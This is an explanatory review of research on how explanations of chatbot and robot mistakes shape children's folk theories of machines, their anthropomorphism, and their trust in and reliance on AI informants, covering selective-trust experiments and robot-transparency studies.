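# How Explanations of AI Mistakes Shape Children's Beliefs About Machines and Their Trust in Them

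## Trust, reliance and the ways an error can be explained

When a chatbot, voice assistant or robot gives a child a wrong answer, an explanation usually follows, whether from the machine, a nearby adult or the child. Psychologists and designers study how that explanation affects the child's beliefs about the machine and willingness to believe it next time. Suppose a nine-year-old asks a chatbot how many moons Mars has, and it says one instead of two. When she points this out, the chatbot replies "I made a mistake", perhaps adding "I'm so sorry". Her father says the chatbot is broken. Her older sister says it isn't broken, it just guesses from patterns in text. Her brother says she asked the question badly. She has reason to doubt everything the chatbot tells her today if she believes her father, but none if she believes her brother.

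In the United States, 36% of nine-year-olds and nearly half of all children aged 9 to 12 have tried an AI chatbot or companion, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) puts AI use among 9- to 12-year-olds at 81%, but it also counts things like search summaries and AI tools in school apps. In the UK, 56% of 8- to 17-year-olds use AI and few of them question its accuracy, according to the communications regulator Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026).

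### What the measures mean

A *folk theory* is a set of everyday, untaught beliefs about how something works, which people use to explain and predict what it does. The nine-year-old already has one about the chatbot. She may believe that it looks things up, that it knows everything, or that it thinks and gets tired as she does. The last belief is an example of *anthropomorphism*, which means attributing human thoughts, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. In a Common Sense Media survey, only 35% of the 9- to 17-year-olds knew that AI cannot tell true statements from false ones. A fluent wrong answer probably surprises many of the others.

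An *informant* is any person or machine that tells a child something. *Trust* is the child's expectation that an informant will be right or helpful, and researchers measure it with ratings or choices. *Honest machines?*, a review of work on children and robots, separates epistemic trust, which depends on an informant's record of being right, from social trust, which is trust in its good will. A child can have a lot of one and little of the other, for example by trusting a grandfather's kindness but not what he says about dinosaurs.

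*Reliance* is acting on what an informant says, however the child reports feeling about the informant. If the girl writes the chatbot's answer, "one moon", in her homework while complaining that the chatbot is rubbish, she has still relied on it.

*Calibration* is how closely a child's trust in an informant, or reliance on it, matches how often that informant is right. The word can also describe the informant's own confidence. *Developmental Shifts in the Use of Accuracy and Calibration* (2026) calls an informant calibrated if it sounds sure when it is right and unsure when it is wrong.

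Calibration can fail in two directions. *Overreliance* is accepting a wrong answer, and its rate is the share of wrong answers the child accepts. *Underreliance* is rejecting a right answer, and its rate is the share of right answers the child rejects. Both definitions come from research on people making decisions with AI advice, which Raees and Papangelis (2026) review in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*.

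An example shows why both rates are worth calculating. Suppose two children ask a chatbot the same 20 questions, and it gets 14 right and 6 wrong. Both children accept 12 of the right answers, but Child A accepts 5 of the wrong ones and Child B accepts 2. Underreliance is 2 out of 14, or 14%, for both. Overreliance is 5 out of 6, or 83%, for A and 2 out of 6, or 33%, for B. Asked afterwards, both may say they trust the chatbot "a lot", even though A now believes five false answers and B believes two.

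B accepts 14 answers, or 70%, which matches the chatbot's 70% accuracy. That match alone is weak evidence that B can tell right answers from wrong ones. A child C who accepted 14 answers at random would, on average, accept about 10 of the right answers and 4 of the wrong ones, for an overreliance of 70% and an underreliance of 30%. C's general level of belief is calibrated to the chatbot's accuracy, but C doesn't know which answers to doubt. Raees and Papangelis reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for the skill C lacks, which is telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference.

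Overreliance and underreliance have to be interpreted together, because a child who rejects every answer has an overreliance of zero and an underreliance of 100%. If a way of explaining errors lowers overreliance, it may only have made the child suspicious, so the child's response to right answers also needs checking.

Children's ratings of how much they trust a machine are an imperfect substitute for counting how often they rely on it, because ratings and behaviour are only loosely related. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a study from outside child psychology, participants' self-rated reliance on an AI system correlated at .425 with how often they followed its recommendations. The ratings therefore accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Ratings and behaviour can differ because, as Raees and Papangelis point out, a person may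 have to rely on a system they don't much trust, or may trust a system highly because it agrees with them.

Children's ratings are also hard to interpret because "trust" may not mean the same thing to the child as it does to the researcher. Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026), in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, had 115 learners aged 8 to 18 build chatbots. Some of the younger ones built a bot to give wrong answers on purpose and still called it trustworthy because it did what they had built it to do. This is a sensible judgement about a tool, but it doesn't show whether the child expects accurate answers, and researchers who recorded only a thumbs up would have missed the child's reasoning. Ozturk and colleagues also note that researchers wrote most existing trust scales for adults.

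### The selective-trust procedure

Psychologists have long had a way around the word "trust" with very young children, which is to watch whom they believe. *Selective trust* means accepting new information from some informants and not others, for example on the strength of past accuracy. Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007), in *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants*, ran the standard procedure with 3- and 4-year-olds, using human informants:

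1. The child watches a film of two women in different coloured shirts. A man puts a familiar object on the table between them, a brush for instance, and asks each woman what it is called. One says it is a brush and the other says it is a plate. They go through four objects this way.
2. After each clip the experimenter repeats both names and asks the child what the object is called. This confirms that the child knows the right word, and so could have noticed who got it wrong.
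3. The experimenter asks which of the two people was not very good at answering the questions.
4. The child sees a photograph of something with no familiar name, such as a sprinkler head, and chooses which woman to ask about it.
5. Both women name the new object with made-up words. One calls it a danu and the other a modi, and the experimenter asks the child which it is. Steps 4 and 5 repeat for four new objects.

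Since the words are invented, the child has little to go on except each woman's record. A child who ignored the record would side with the accurate woman about 50% of the time, or on two objects out of four. One child in sixteen would score four out of four by luck. A single child's score is therefore weak evidence, so researchers test whether the group does better than 50%. Pasquini and colleagues also varied how accurate each woman was (for example, one named three of four objects correctly and the other named none) to see whether children track how often a speaker is wrong or stop trusting her after one error.

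Li and Yow (2024), in *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant more*, tested children with one informant and no rival speaker. Each of 120 Singaporean children aged 3 to 5 saw either a robot or a human adult name familiar objects, accurately or inaccurately. The researchers then measured whether the children would accept new names from the same informant.

The chance level in this version depends on the options the child is given. Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024), in *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, had 4- to 7-year-olds play an online guessing game with a partner on video. The partner was either a woman or a Nao, a 58 cm tall humanoid *social robot* (a robot built to talk and gesture with people). For each object, the partner recommended one of three made-up words, so a child who guessed blindly would agree with the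 partner one time in three. When a child can only accept or reject the partner's word, chance is nominally 50%, but that is a poor baseline if children tend to agree with whoever is speaking.

Young children seem to believe a previously inaccurate person when nobody else is talking. *In the absence of conflicting testimony young children trust inaccurate informants* reports three experiments with 182 children aged 3 and 4, who systematically accepted what such a person told them. Testing children with one informant or with two can therefore give opposite answers about the same informant. With two, the researcher measures a preference, and a child who always prefers the accurate informant might still believe the other one if there were nobody else to ask. A child alone with a chatbot has only one informant.

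Most two-informant studies can't yield a rate of overreliance either, because a made-up word for a sprinkler head is neither right nor wrong. Flanagan and colleagues' game comes closer because it designates one of three words as correct. The partner recommends the correct word on the first four trials and a wrong one on the last four. The share of those last four recommendations that a child follows is a kind of overreliance rate. The measure is coarse, because each choice moves it by 25 percentage points, and it includes the first wrong trial, when the child had no warning.

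Some experiments test memory for the new word instead of choice, but children can remember a speaker's word without quite accepting it. *The role of speaker accuracy and mutual exclusivity* (Banerjee and Gangopadhyay, 2026) describes an experiment in which 4- and 5-year-olds learned new words from either a knowledgeable or an ignorant speaker. The children answered correctly in both cases when asked which object the speaker had called a modi, but they tended to go with the knowledgeable speaker when asked which object *is* a modi.

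### Sorting the explanations

None of these procedures requires anyone to explain why the informant was wrong. An *error explanation* is any such account, whether it comes from the machine, an adult or the child. The most useful way to sort these explanations is by what the speaker blames for the error, because that determines what a listener should expect from the next answer.

| What the speaker blames | What the child might hear | What to expect of the next answer, if this is true |
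|---|---|---|
| Missing information | "It doesn't have this year's results" | Fine, unless the question needs something else it lacks |
| Lack of ability | "It's no good at maths" | Wrong again on the same sort of question |
| Accident | "Oops, I made a mistake" | Probably fine |
| Intention | "Ha ha, I told you the wrong one" | Suspect on any subject |
| Mechanical fault | "It's broken" | Suspect until someone repairs it |
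| The system's design | "It guesses from patterns" | Often right, sometimes wrong, and hard to tell which |
| The user | "You asked it badly" | Fine, if the child asks better |

Children come up with most of these explanations without help. At the end of the guessing game, Flanagan and colleagues asked each child why the partner had started giving wrong answers. Their coding scheme includes categories for an accident, a trick, a partner who "doesn't know the answer", a broken machine, a game that got harder, a tired partner, and children who thought they had pressed the wrong thing. It also includes a category for the idea that the partner wanted the children to think for themselves.

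The borders between such categories are blurry. Two trained coders sorted the children's answers independently and then settled their differences by discussion. For at least one category, their agreement before discussion was as low as 0.264 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Flanagan and colleagues also put "he's a robot" and "it's broken" under one heading, mechanical properties. For a chatbot, these are better kept separate, because a fault is temporary and somebody can fix it, while a system in perfect working order can still tend to produce plausible falsehoods. The father's and the sister's explanations both refer to the machinery, but they lead to quite different expectations about how the chatbot will behave tomorrow.

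Missing information and lack of ability also look alike, since both leave the child without a right answer, but preschoolers can respond to them differently. In *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers*, 3-year-olds preferred a knowledgeable speaker to an ignorant one, but did not reliably prefer an accurate speaker to one who got names wrong.

An *excuse* is an explanation that blames an error on passing circumstances, such as missing information, an accident, a temporary fault or a badly worded question, rather than on the informant's general ability. An explanation that cites a lack of ability, or a design that will keep producing the same errors, is not an excuse. An excuse can be true, but a false one is a problem because it gives the child reason to expect better answers than the machine will give.

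The table omits "I'm so sorry" because an apology expresses regret without saying what caused the error. It belongs under *trust repair*, which covers any attempt to restore trust after an error by apology, explanation, promise or correction. In practice apologies come with an explanation, so a careful experiment has to separate the two. Flanagan and colleagues did this by having some partners say "oops I made a mistake" and others say the same words and then apologise.

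### From the error to the next answer

Explaining an error to a child can change what she believes about the machine, which can change how much she trusts it and whether she relies on its next answer. The chatbot gets the moons wrong, the sister explains the mistake, and the girl comes to think of the chatbot as a thing that guesses. She then expects less of it and looks up the next answer before writing it down. Any of these steps can fail. The girl may not believe her sister, or she may believe her but see no connection with a question about volcanoes. She may also distrust the chatbot thoroughly but copy its answer anyway because the homework is due.

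The role of belief is the step most open to doubt, because a child might learn to tune out a speaker who keeps being wrong without forming any theory about why. Schütte, Mani and Behne (2020) tested this in *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* by reversing the usual order. Their 5-year-olds first heard two people make rival claims about which of two objects was the "Mido", and only afterwards learned which person named familiar things correctly. Tuning out could not have affected what the children took in, because neither speaker had a record yet. Of the 37 children who chose one object, 29 chose the one the reliable speaker had pointed to, and 16 of those 29 gave the speaker's reliability as their reason. So at least some 5-year-olds reason from a judgement about the person.

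In *Children's and adults' trust in and impressions of inaccurate informants* (Ronfard and Lane, 2019), children aged 4 to 7 played six rounds of a game in which a person told them where to find a hidden sticker and was wrong every time. The children's trust in the claims dropped quickly, but their impressions of the person's intelligence, niceness and intentions became only slightly more negative. Either a small change in these beliefs can cause a large loss of trust, or some of the loss did not depend on these beliefs.

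Both of those studies used human informants, and neither varied the explanation. To test how explanations affect children's beliefs about a machine and, through those beliefs, their trust in it, an experiment would have to show every child the same error, vary only the explanation, ask the children what they now think the machine is like, and record which of its later answers they accept, both right and wrong. Few experiments with children come close to doing all of this.

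## What children think goes on inside a machine

Children interpret explanations of AI mistakes using their existing folk theories about machines. A child who thinks a robot is a small person will understand "Oops, I made a mistake" differently from a child who thinks it plays back sentences that somebody typed in. Psychologists have collected such theories for about a century, beginning with theories about objects that couldn't talk.

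In the 1920s the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget asked children whether things like the sun, the wind or a bicycle were alive and knew what they were doing. He called the habit of treating objects as living or conscious *animism*, and thought children grew out of it in stages. The youngest children counted almost anything active as alive. Older children limited life to things that move, then to things that move by themselves, and by about age 11 or 12 to animals and plants.

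Children can't judge a machine by its movement if it sits still and plays games. Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, interviewed children about electronic toys for her book *The Second Self* (1984). One toy, Merlin, played noughts and crosses and occasionally made mistakes that let the child win. When the same winning moves failed the next time, some children accused Merlin of cheating. Others said it couldn't cheat because it didn't know it was cheating. Turkle concluded that children judged these toys by what they seemed to know, feel and intend, and no longer by how they moved.

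In 2012, Peter Kahn and colleagues reported on 90 children and teenagers, aged 9, 12 and 15, who each spent about 15 minutes with a talking humanoid robot called Robovie. At the end, an adult put Robovie in a closet while it protested. Most participants said that Robovie was intelligent, had feelings and could be a friend, but they also thought it was fine for people to buy and sell it. Kahn's group proposed that these views made sense together, because social robots may belong to a new category of being, somewhere between person and object.

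Children may instead have only the two old categories and be unable to decide which one applies. Asking "Is it alive?" won't show which explanation is right, because a child with a new category and a child undecided between the two old ones may both answer "sort of".

### Minds and feelings, from age 4 to 11

Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023), in *The minds of machines*, asked 127 children aged 4 to 11 in the north-eastern United States more detailed questions about which human qualities they saw in a Roomba (a robot vacuum cleaner), Amazon's voice assistant Alexa and the humanoid robot Nao. Each child watched a short clip of the machine doing its normal job, then said whether it could think, feel pain, get scared, know good from bad and so on, on a scale from 0 ("no") to 3 ("a lot").

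The answers formed three clusters. One covered experiences such as hunger, pain and fear, and another covered mental abilities such as thinking and choosing. The third was about whether it was wrong to hit or yell at the machine.

On mental abilities, Alexa averaged 1.06, close to Nao's 1.19, even though Alexa is a voice in a grey cylinder and Nao has a face, arms and legs. Roomba averaged 0.66. On experiences, Nao scored well above Roomba (0.83 against 0.35), while Alexa's score was not reliably different from Roomba's. Speech seems to be enough to suggest thought, while a humanlike body helps to suggest feelings. If so, children might believe a chatbot can think a good deal but not feel much pain, although the researchers didn't ask about chatbots.

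Even the higher averages are only slightly above 1, which meant "a little bit", and they fall with age. The score for mental abilities fell by about 0.16 per year of age, or roughly 1.1 points between ages 4 and 11. The scores for experiences fell by 0.18 to 0.25 a year, fastest for Nao. Contact with technology made no detectable difference once the researchers allowed for age. This is evidence against the idea that children learn what these devices are simply by living with them, but the measure was crude, since a parent only reported which of four kinds of device the child had come across.

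Children of all ages tended to say that hitting or yelling at the machines was wrong, but children can give this same answer while holding quite different beliefs about how machines work. In Duke University's account of the study, one 10-year-old said that yelling might break the microphone sensors, and another said "the robot will actually feel really sad."

Flanagan and colleagues also asked children whether a machine has any choice about what it does. They described each machine doing something that a person had programmed it to do, such as cleaning only the bedroom. Between 54% and 58% of the children, depending on the machine, said it could have chosen to do otherwise. The odds of that answer fell by 37% with each year of age, but older children were more likely to say that the machine had done it "on purpose". These answers are consistent if older children take "on purpose" to mean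 "by design", as the researchers had anticipated they might.

However, when the machine hurt somebody's toe while doing its job, only 4 of 121 children said Roomba had meant to, and only 8 of 119 said Nao had. So children who think a machine can choose freely still don't readily suspect it of meaning harm. Giving a wrong answer is different from hurting someone, but children may well tend to assume that it was also an accident before anyone offers an explanation.

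### Machines that know everything

A child can stop believing that a machine has feelings and still believe that it knows everything. Valentina Andries and Judy Robertson surveyed and interviewed Scottish primary school pupils aged 6 to 11 for the University of Edinburgh study *'Alexa doesn't have that many feelings'* (2023). Most overestimated how intelligent voice assistants are but were unsure whether the assistants had feelings or made their own decisions.

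Older children set some limits on what they think a machine might know. Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch, whose work Flanagan and colleagues summarise, found that younger children were more willing than older ones to trust a voice assistant for personal information as well as facts. An older child might ask Alexa for the capital of Peru but not for a classmate's favourite food. This distinction is an improvement, but it doesn't protect children from wrong answers to factual questions.

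Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2025), in *Children's Mental Models of AI Reasoning*, looked at where children think a machine's answers come from. At a university outreach event in the United States, 106 children in grades 3 to 8 (about 8 to 14 years old) tried puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a test that researchers use on AI systems. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, then applies it to a new grid. Afterwards the children wrote down whether AI could solve such puzzles and, if so, how. (It could: OpenAI's o3 model had scored 87.5% on the test in December 2024.)

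The researchers found three models of AI reasoning in the children's answers. Thirty-four children had an *inherent* model, in which AI can reason simply because it is AI. "Cause they are robots and are very smart," wrote one fifth-grader. Some of these children pointed to AI's speed, and one thought AI had probably made the puzzles.

Another 34 had a *deductive* model, in which AI applies rules or knowledge that it gets from the programmer, the user's instructions or the internet. The remaining 38 had an *inductive* model, in which AI learns patterns from examples. As one sixth-grader put it, "if it gets enough data to train, then it can learn".

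The inherent model became less common with age, and no child in grades 7 or 8 used it. The inductive model became more common and was the leading one by grade 7. The kinds of AI a child had used were not reliably linked to which model the child held, so here too there is little sign that using the technology teaches children how it works. The exact grades are somewhat uncertain because the sample included only two third-graders and eight eighth-graders, and the researchers classified each child from a short written answer.

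Dangol and colleagues didn't ask these children to explain wrong answers, but each model has consequences for the errors a child should expect.

The inherent model cannot explain ordinary error. If a machine "knows everything", as one 9-year-old told the researchers, a wrong answer about how many moons Mars has must mean that the machine is broken, that it is joking, or that the child is wrong. The last explanation is the worrying one, because the child may give up a correct belief to keep believing that the machine knows everything.

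A child with a deductive model of a machine sees an error as somebody's oversight: the programmer left something out, the website was wrong, or the user gave bad instructions. That child should expect the same wrong answer every time until somebody fixes the problem, and should readily accept the explanation "you asked it badly". Chatbots, however, can answer a question correctly once and incorrectly the next time, even if nobody has changed anything.

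The inductive model is closest to the truth about chatbots, and it predicts errors on subjects where the examples were few or misleading. But it can also mislead children. Several added that AI improves with practice, and one 10-year-old thought it would learn from his group's answers to the puzzles. A child who believes this may correct a chatbot and assume that it won't repeat the mistake with her or anyone else.

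Children also have ideas about what AI will get wrong. In an earlier session, Dangol and colleagues asked eight children to design puzzles that would be easy for them but hard for AI. An 8-year-old wrote a baseball riddle because AI wouldn't "get the joke". A 9-year-old asked how to start a relationship, and a 14-year-old drew a zombie, a witch, a unicorn and a ghost and asked for the odd one out. These all depend on humour or human experience. None of the puzzles the researchers describe is a plain question of fact, the kind where a fluent wrong answer is hardest to notice. However, the request for a "puzzle" may have steered the children away from facts. Sessions in which children watch AI fail give better evidence of what they make of its errors.

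### Does belief in a mind cause trust?

If children trust machines because they see minds in them, an explanation such as "it doesn't really think" should reduce that trust. *What makes a good robot teacher?* (Young, 2020) describes two experiments by psychologists Kimberly Brink and Henry Wellman. In the first, 60 three-year-olds watched two Nao robots name familiar objects, one correctly and the other incorrectly. The children then preferred to learn new words from the accurate robot, and this preference was stronger among those who believed the robots could think and make choices.

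In the second experiment, Brink and Wellman showed 47 other 3-year-olds a pair of faceless machines that looked a bit like plastic sea urchins and had the same robotic voice. These children could tell which machine had been accurate, but they didn't consistently trust it over the other one. Their beliefs about the machines' minds made no difference to whether they trusted the accurate one.

Brink and Wellman found that children who saw more of a mind in the robots were better at favouring the accurate one, not simply more trusting of robots. Perhaps a child has to think of a robot as something that can know or not know before its mistakes count against it. But the correlation can't establish this, because a 3-year-old who talks well and pays attention might score higher on both measures for that reason alone. The second experiment doesn't isolate belief in a mind either, because its machines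 also lacked faces and limbs and didn't interact with anyone.

Flanagan and colleagues did not replicate the link in their word-guessing game with 4- to 7-year-olds. Several differences between the two studies might matter. Each child in the guessing game had only one partner, so there was no accurate alternative to prefer. The children also answered questions about the partner's mind after it had made four errors, which could have changed their view of its mind.

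Comparisons between robots and people also show no simple link between how much mind children see in a partner and how much they trust it. In *Shall I Trust You?* (Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues, 2020), preschool and school-age children played with either a person or a humanoid robot, and the study found no substantial difference in how much they trusted their partner. If trust rose steadily with perceived mind, the children should have trusted the person clearly more.

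A stronger test is to change what children believe about a robot's mind and see whether their trust changes too. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025), in *The Minds That Matter*, did this in three studies with 287 American children aged 6 to 9. The children saw pictures of Nao robots that differed only in colour. The experimenter said the "Mind" robot could figure things out, remember and make choices, the "Heart" robot could feel happy, sad or loving, and the "Body" robot could get hungry, tired or sick. A fourth robot could do none of these things.

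In the second study, the experimenter told the children what each robot could and could not do, and checked that they had understood. On a scale from 0 to 3, how much the children wanted to learn from each robot averaged 2.02 for the Mind robot, 1.62 for the Heart robot, 1.51 for the Body robot and 0.99 for the robot with none of these abilities. They rated the Mind robot the smartest and the Heart robot the nicest.

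In the third study, 48 children heard the robots give rival names for unfamiliar objects and chose which name to accept, as in the selective-trust procedure. From about age seven and a half, children sided with the Mind robot over the Heart robot more often than chance, with an estimated probability of at least 63%. Younger children had no reliable preference. Another 48 children chose which robot's example to follow in giving stickers, toys and cookies to children who had none. They did not reliably prefer either the Mind or the Heart robot at any age.

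This is causal evidence, since the experimenter supplied the beliefs. It also shows that "a mind" is too broad a term for what children care about. Believing that a robot can feel love makes it seem nice, but doesn't make older children accept its name for a sprinkler head. However, the Mind robot was described as able to figure things out and remember them, which are skills as much as signs of an inner life, so a child might prefer it just because it sounds competent. The robots also had no record of right or wrong answers, so the study doesn't show whether a child would go on trusting the Mind robot after it had made mistakes.

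Children who see a mind in a robot may find it creepy rather than more appealing. *Creepiness Creeps In* reports that whether children find robots creepy depends on whether they think the robots have humanlike minds, and that this uneasiness develops during childhood.

### Telling children that a robot has no mind

The reverse experiment is to tell children what a robot lacks. Early attempts had little effect. In *Effects of Framing a Robot as a Social Agent* (2013), researchers introduced a robot to some children as a friend and to others as a machine. The two groups differed slightly in gaze but not in their reported beliefs about the robot's mind. In *Transparency about a robot's lack of human psychological capacities* (2020), van Straten, Peter and colleagues suggest that calling a robot a machine has little effect because, to children, something people built can also think and feel.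 They therefore decided to tell children directly that the robot had no mind.

In one experiment, 144 Dutch children aged 8 and 9 were randomly divided into two equal groups. Each child spent about 12 minutes with a Nao robot that chatted, acted out sports for the child to guess, told a story and danced. An experimenter interrupted 14 times. With one group she made general remarks, for example that fairy tales often have dragons in them. She told the other group about Nao's limits, saying that it had no favourite colour, didn't care about losing and couldn't think for itself. The robot's script was the same for both groups. Afterwards the children answered a questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 5.

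| What the questions measured | Children who heard what Nao lacks | Children who heard general remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Nao is alive | 1.79 | 2.95 |
| Nao thinks, feels and chooses | 1.60 | 3.53 |
| Nao is like me | 1.89 | 2.74 |
| Being with Nao feels like being with a person | 3.46 | 3.78 |
| Closeness to Nao | 3.75 | 3.89 |
| Trust in Nao | 3.89 | 4.33 |

The difference in closeness was small enough to be due to chance, but the other differences were statistically reliable. So the children largely accepted that Nao had no thoughts or feelings, but felt about as friendly towards it as before. Some of the change in belief may be children repeating the experimenter, whose remarks closely matched some of the questions. But a second measure of anthropomorphism, worded differently, also fell.

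The children also placed Nao on a nine-point scale from human (1) to machine (9). Those who had heard the general remarks gave it an average of 5.03, almost exactly in the middle. Those who had been told 14 times what it lacked still gave it an average of only 6.00. These ratings fit Kahn's proposal of a new category, a possibility van Straten and colleagues mention. You would also expect them from children who know that Nao is a machine and can see that it has a face.

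The fall in trust could have more than one cause. Van Straten and colleagues point out that the children may have thought Nao was hiding something, since the adult kept revealing facts the robot had left out. To prove her point, the experimenter had the child give Nao an answer it couldn't handle, and explained that its computer held only sentences about fries or pancakes. She also turned it to face the wrong way, and it carried on regardless. The children therefore saw errors together with an explanation that blamed the system's design. The other group saw neither demonstration, so the study can't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of watching the robot fail.

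Trust ratings also varied nearly twice as much among the children who heard what Nao lacked (a standard deviation of 0.94, against 0.53). Some of these children probably lost a lot of trust and others hardly any.

In a later experiment, *Transparent robots* (2023), van Straten's group had the robot itself, rather than an adult, tell children that it was a machine and lacked human psychological capacities. The 276 children were aged 8 to 10. This time, both trust and closeness were lower than with a robot that, again, gave no such information. Hearing "I have no feelings" may put children off more when it comes from a new friend than from an adult standing beside it, but the two experiments differ in other ways and nobody has compared the two speakers directly.

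A robot doesn't always lose trust by admitting a limitation. In *Can You Help Me?*, Flanagan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a robot built trust with children by asking for their help, and that emotional requests made the children feel closer to it. A request for help presents the robot as a partner in need, which a statement that it has no feelings would contradict.

### What mediation means

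The 2023 experiment also tested why trust fell. The data fit the explanation that anthropomorphism mediated the effect, meaning that the robot's statements made children see it as less humanlike, which in turn made them trust it less. Anthropomorphism also mediated the fall in closeness. The children's sense that the robot was similar to themselves mediated only the fall in closeness.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that the robot's statements lower anthropomorphism by 1 point. Suppose also that, among children who heard the same statements, those who are 1 point lower on anthropomorphism are 0.3 points lower on trust. Multiplying these numbers gives an indirect effect of −0.3. If trust fell by 0.4 points in total, 0.3 points of that fall came through lower anthropomorphism and 0.1 came about in some other way.

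The evidence that the robot's statements reduced anthropomorphism is stronger than the evidence that anthropomorphism affected trust. Children were randomly assigned to hear the statements or not, so the fall in anthropomorphism can be attributed to them. But how humanlike each child found the robot was not randomly assigned. A child who enjoyed the session more might have rated the robot as both more humanlike and more trustworthy, which would link the two ratings even if neither belief affected the other. The mediation result makes the causal explanation more plausible but does not prove it.

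### Less trust is not better calibration

The trust questions in the 2020 experiment mostly measured social trust. They asked whether the child could trust Nao, whether Nao was honest and trustworthy, and whether it could keep a secret. They didn't ask about accuracy, and trust is well calibrated only when it matches accuracy. The results therefore show that children trusted the robot less once they understood it better, but not that their trust became better calibrated.

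Children seem to distinguish between trusting a robot as a piece of technology and trusting it as a companion. For *Technological and interpersonal trust in child-robot interaction* (2018), researchers asked 87 children aged 7 to 11 why they trusted a robot they had just met. Some children gave reasons of the first kind, some gave reasons of the second, and a third group gave technological reasons for trusting the robot as a companion. A child might trust a robot with a secret, for example, because it is a machine and has no one to tell.

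Reducing children's social trust in machines may be worthwhile in itself. *Honest machines?* argues that children often attribute too much social character to machines, while adults are at relatively greater risk of putting too much trust in the information machines provide. A child who thinks Alexa can keep a secret is wrong in a way that matters in practice, because Alexa stores transcripts in the account of the device's owner, who is usually a parent. But the child could learn that Alexa has no feelings and still not know about the transcripts.

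The researchers didn't record which of the robot's right and wrong answers each group would accept. The children who gave lower trust ratings might accept fewer of its errors, be suspicious of all its answers, or rely on it just as much.

Some of the experimenter's remarks could even have increased children's reliance on the robot for facts. She told them that robots can only say what is in their computer. A child with a deductive model of AI, who assumes that people put correct information into computers, could take that as a reason to believe the robot's next answer.

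## How errors change children's trust when nobody explains them

If a robot's mistake hardly bothers a child, an apology has little trust to repair, but if the mistake ruins her trust, a good excuse could make a large difference. It therefore helps to know how children react to a machine's unexplained errors before asking what an explanation does.

In the most direct comparison between a robot and a person, Li and Yow paired each of 120 preschoolers with one informant, either a Nao robot or a woman. According to Asia Research News' *Robots versus humans*, the woman matched her movements to the robot's. A separate experimenter sat next to the child and asked the questions, so the child wouldn't feel pressured to agree with the informant.

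Children accepted new names from the accurate robot about as readily as from the accurate woman. Li and Yow split the sample at the median age of 4.58 years and found that the older half distrusted the inaccurate robot and the inaccurate woman about equally, while the younger half trusted the inaccurate robot less. The younger children seem to give a person who calls a ball a book some benefit of the doubt that they don't give a robot.

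Young children tend to believe what people tell them, but in an earlier conference abstract, *Do children really have a trust bias?*, Li and Yow suggested that children may not readily extend this habit to robots. In a later analysis by age, they limited this claim to the younger half of their sample. They describe the change with age as a shift from trust based on "who you are" to trust based on "what you know". The dividing line of 4.58 years is only the middle of their sample, so it may not mark a particular change in children at that age.

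### Who is speaking and who is right

Three-year-olds do take a machine's accuracy into account. In *What? That's Not a Chair!*, Geiskkovitch, Thiessen and colleagues (2019) introduced children at a Winnipeg daycare to two live Nao robots. The 17 children in the analysis had an average age of 3.65 years. The robots looked and sounded the same, but one named four familiar objects correctly and the other got them all wrong. Each robot then called a different unfamiliar object a "ferber", and the experimenter asked the child for the ferber. Children handed over the accurate robot's object 71% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

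In *A Human-like Mind Improves Preschoolers Trust in Robots* (Brink and Wellman, 2018), three-year-olds also preferred the accurate one of two robots. Geiskkovitch and colleagues cite a similar finding by Danovitch and Alzahabi that 3- to 5-year-olds relied on whichever of two computer informants had been right before.

In these experiments both informants were machines of the same kind, so they differed mainly in accuracy. When one informant is a person and the other is a machine, children can weigh that difference as well as accuracy. Concordia University's *Preschoolers prefer to learn from a competent robot than an incompetent human* (2023) describes an experiment in which Anna-Elisabeth Baumann and colleagues showed 3- and 5-year-olds a video of a woman sitting beside a Nao robot. The robot named everything correctly, while the woman called a car a book and a cup a dog. Both then made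 up names for things like the top of a turkey baster. The 5-year-olds were much more likely to use the robot's word, but the 3-year-olds had no preference.

Baumann and colleagues got similar results with new groups of children when they replaced Nao with Cozmo, a small robot shaped like a truck. They also asked the children whether robots have biological organs or mechanical gears inside. The 3-year-olds chose a mix of the two, and the 5-year-olds mostly chose gears. So the older children sided with the robot knowing it was a machine, not because they had mistaken it for a sort of person.

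The 3-year-olds' behavior is harder to explain. They may have been torn between the accurate informant and the human one, or they may have lost track of who had said what. In *Do preschoolers trust a competent robot pointer?* (2024), 3-year-olds watched a robot point at a toy inside a transparent box while a person pointed at an empty one. When the boxes were opaque, the children turned to the robot for help more often, which they could hardly have done if they had forgotten that it had been right.

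Children who turned to the robot for help did not necessarily follow it. *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots* (Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann, 2026) reports that 3-year-olds noticed which informant was accurate but were reluctant to side with a reliable robot against an unreliable person. By age 5, children followed accurate robots even when the robots showed very little sign of agency. The 3-year-olds therefore seem torn, at least when nobody is speaking.

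Children might also side with an accurate robot over an inaccurate woman simply because they like robots, which can be checked by swapping the roles. In an experiment with 107 children aged 4 to 6 at a kindergarten in south-eastern China, the robot Nao was always right and a woman always wrong for about half of the children, and the reverse was true for the others. The children accepted the accurate Nao's name for a new object 87% of the time, and the accurate woman's 77%. With unfamiliar claims about physics, living things and numbers, they sided with the accurate informant 64% to 75% of the time, depending on the subject and on who was accurate. Liking robots may have added to their trust in Nao, but it can't explain why they favoured the woman when she had been right.

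In *When is it right for a robot to be wrong?*, Stower, Kappas and Sommer (2024) showed online videos to 111 children aged 3 to 6, and also varied whether the robot or the human was accurate. When only one informant had been accurate, children again preferred the new names that informant gave. A third group saw a robot and a human who were both accurate, and these children tended to prefer the robot.

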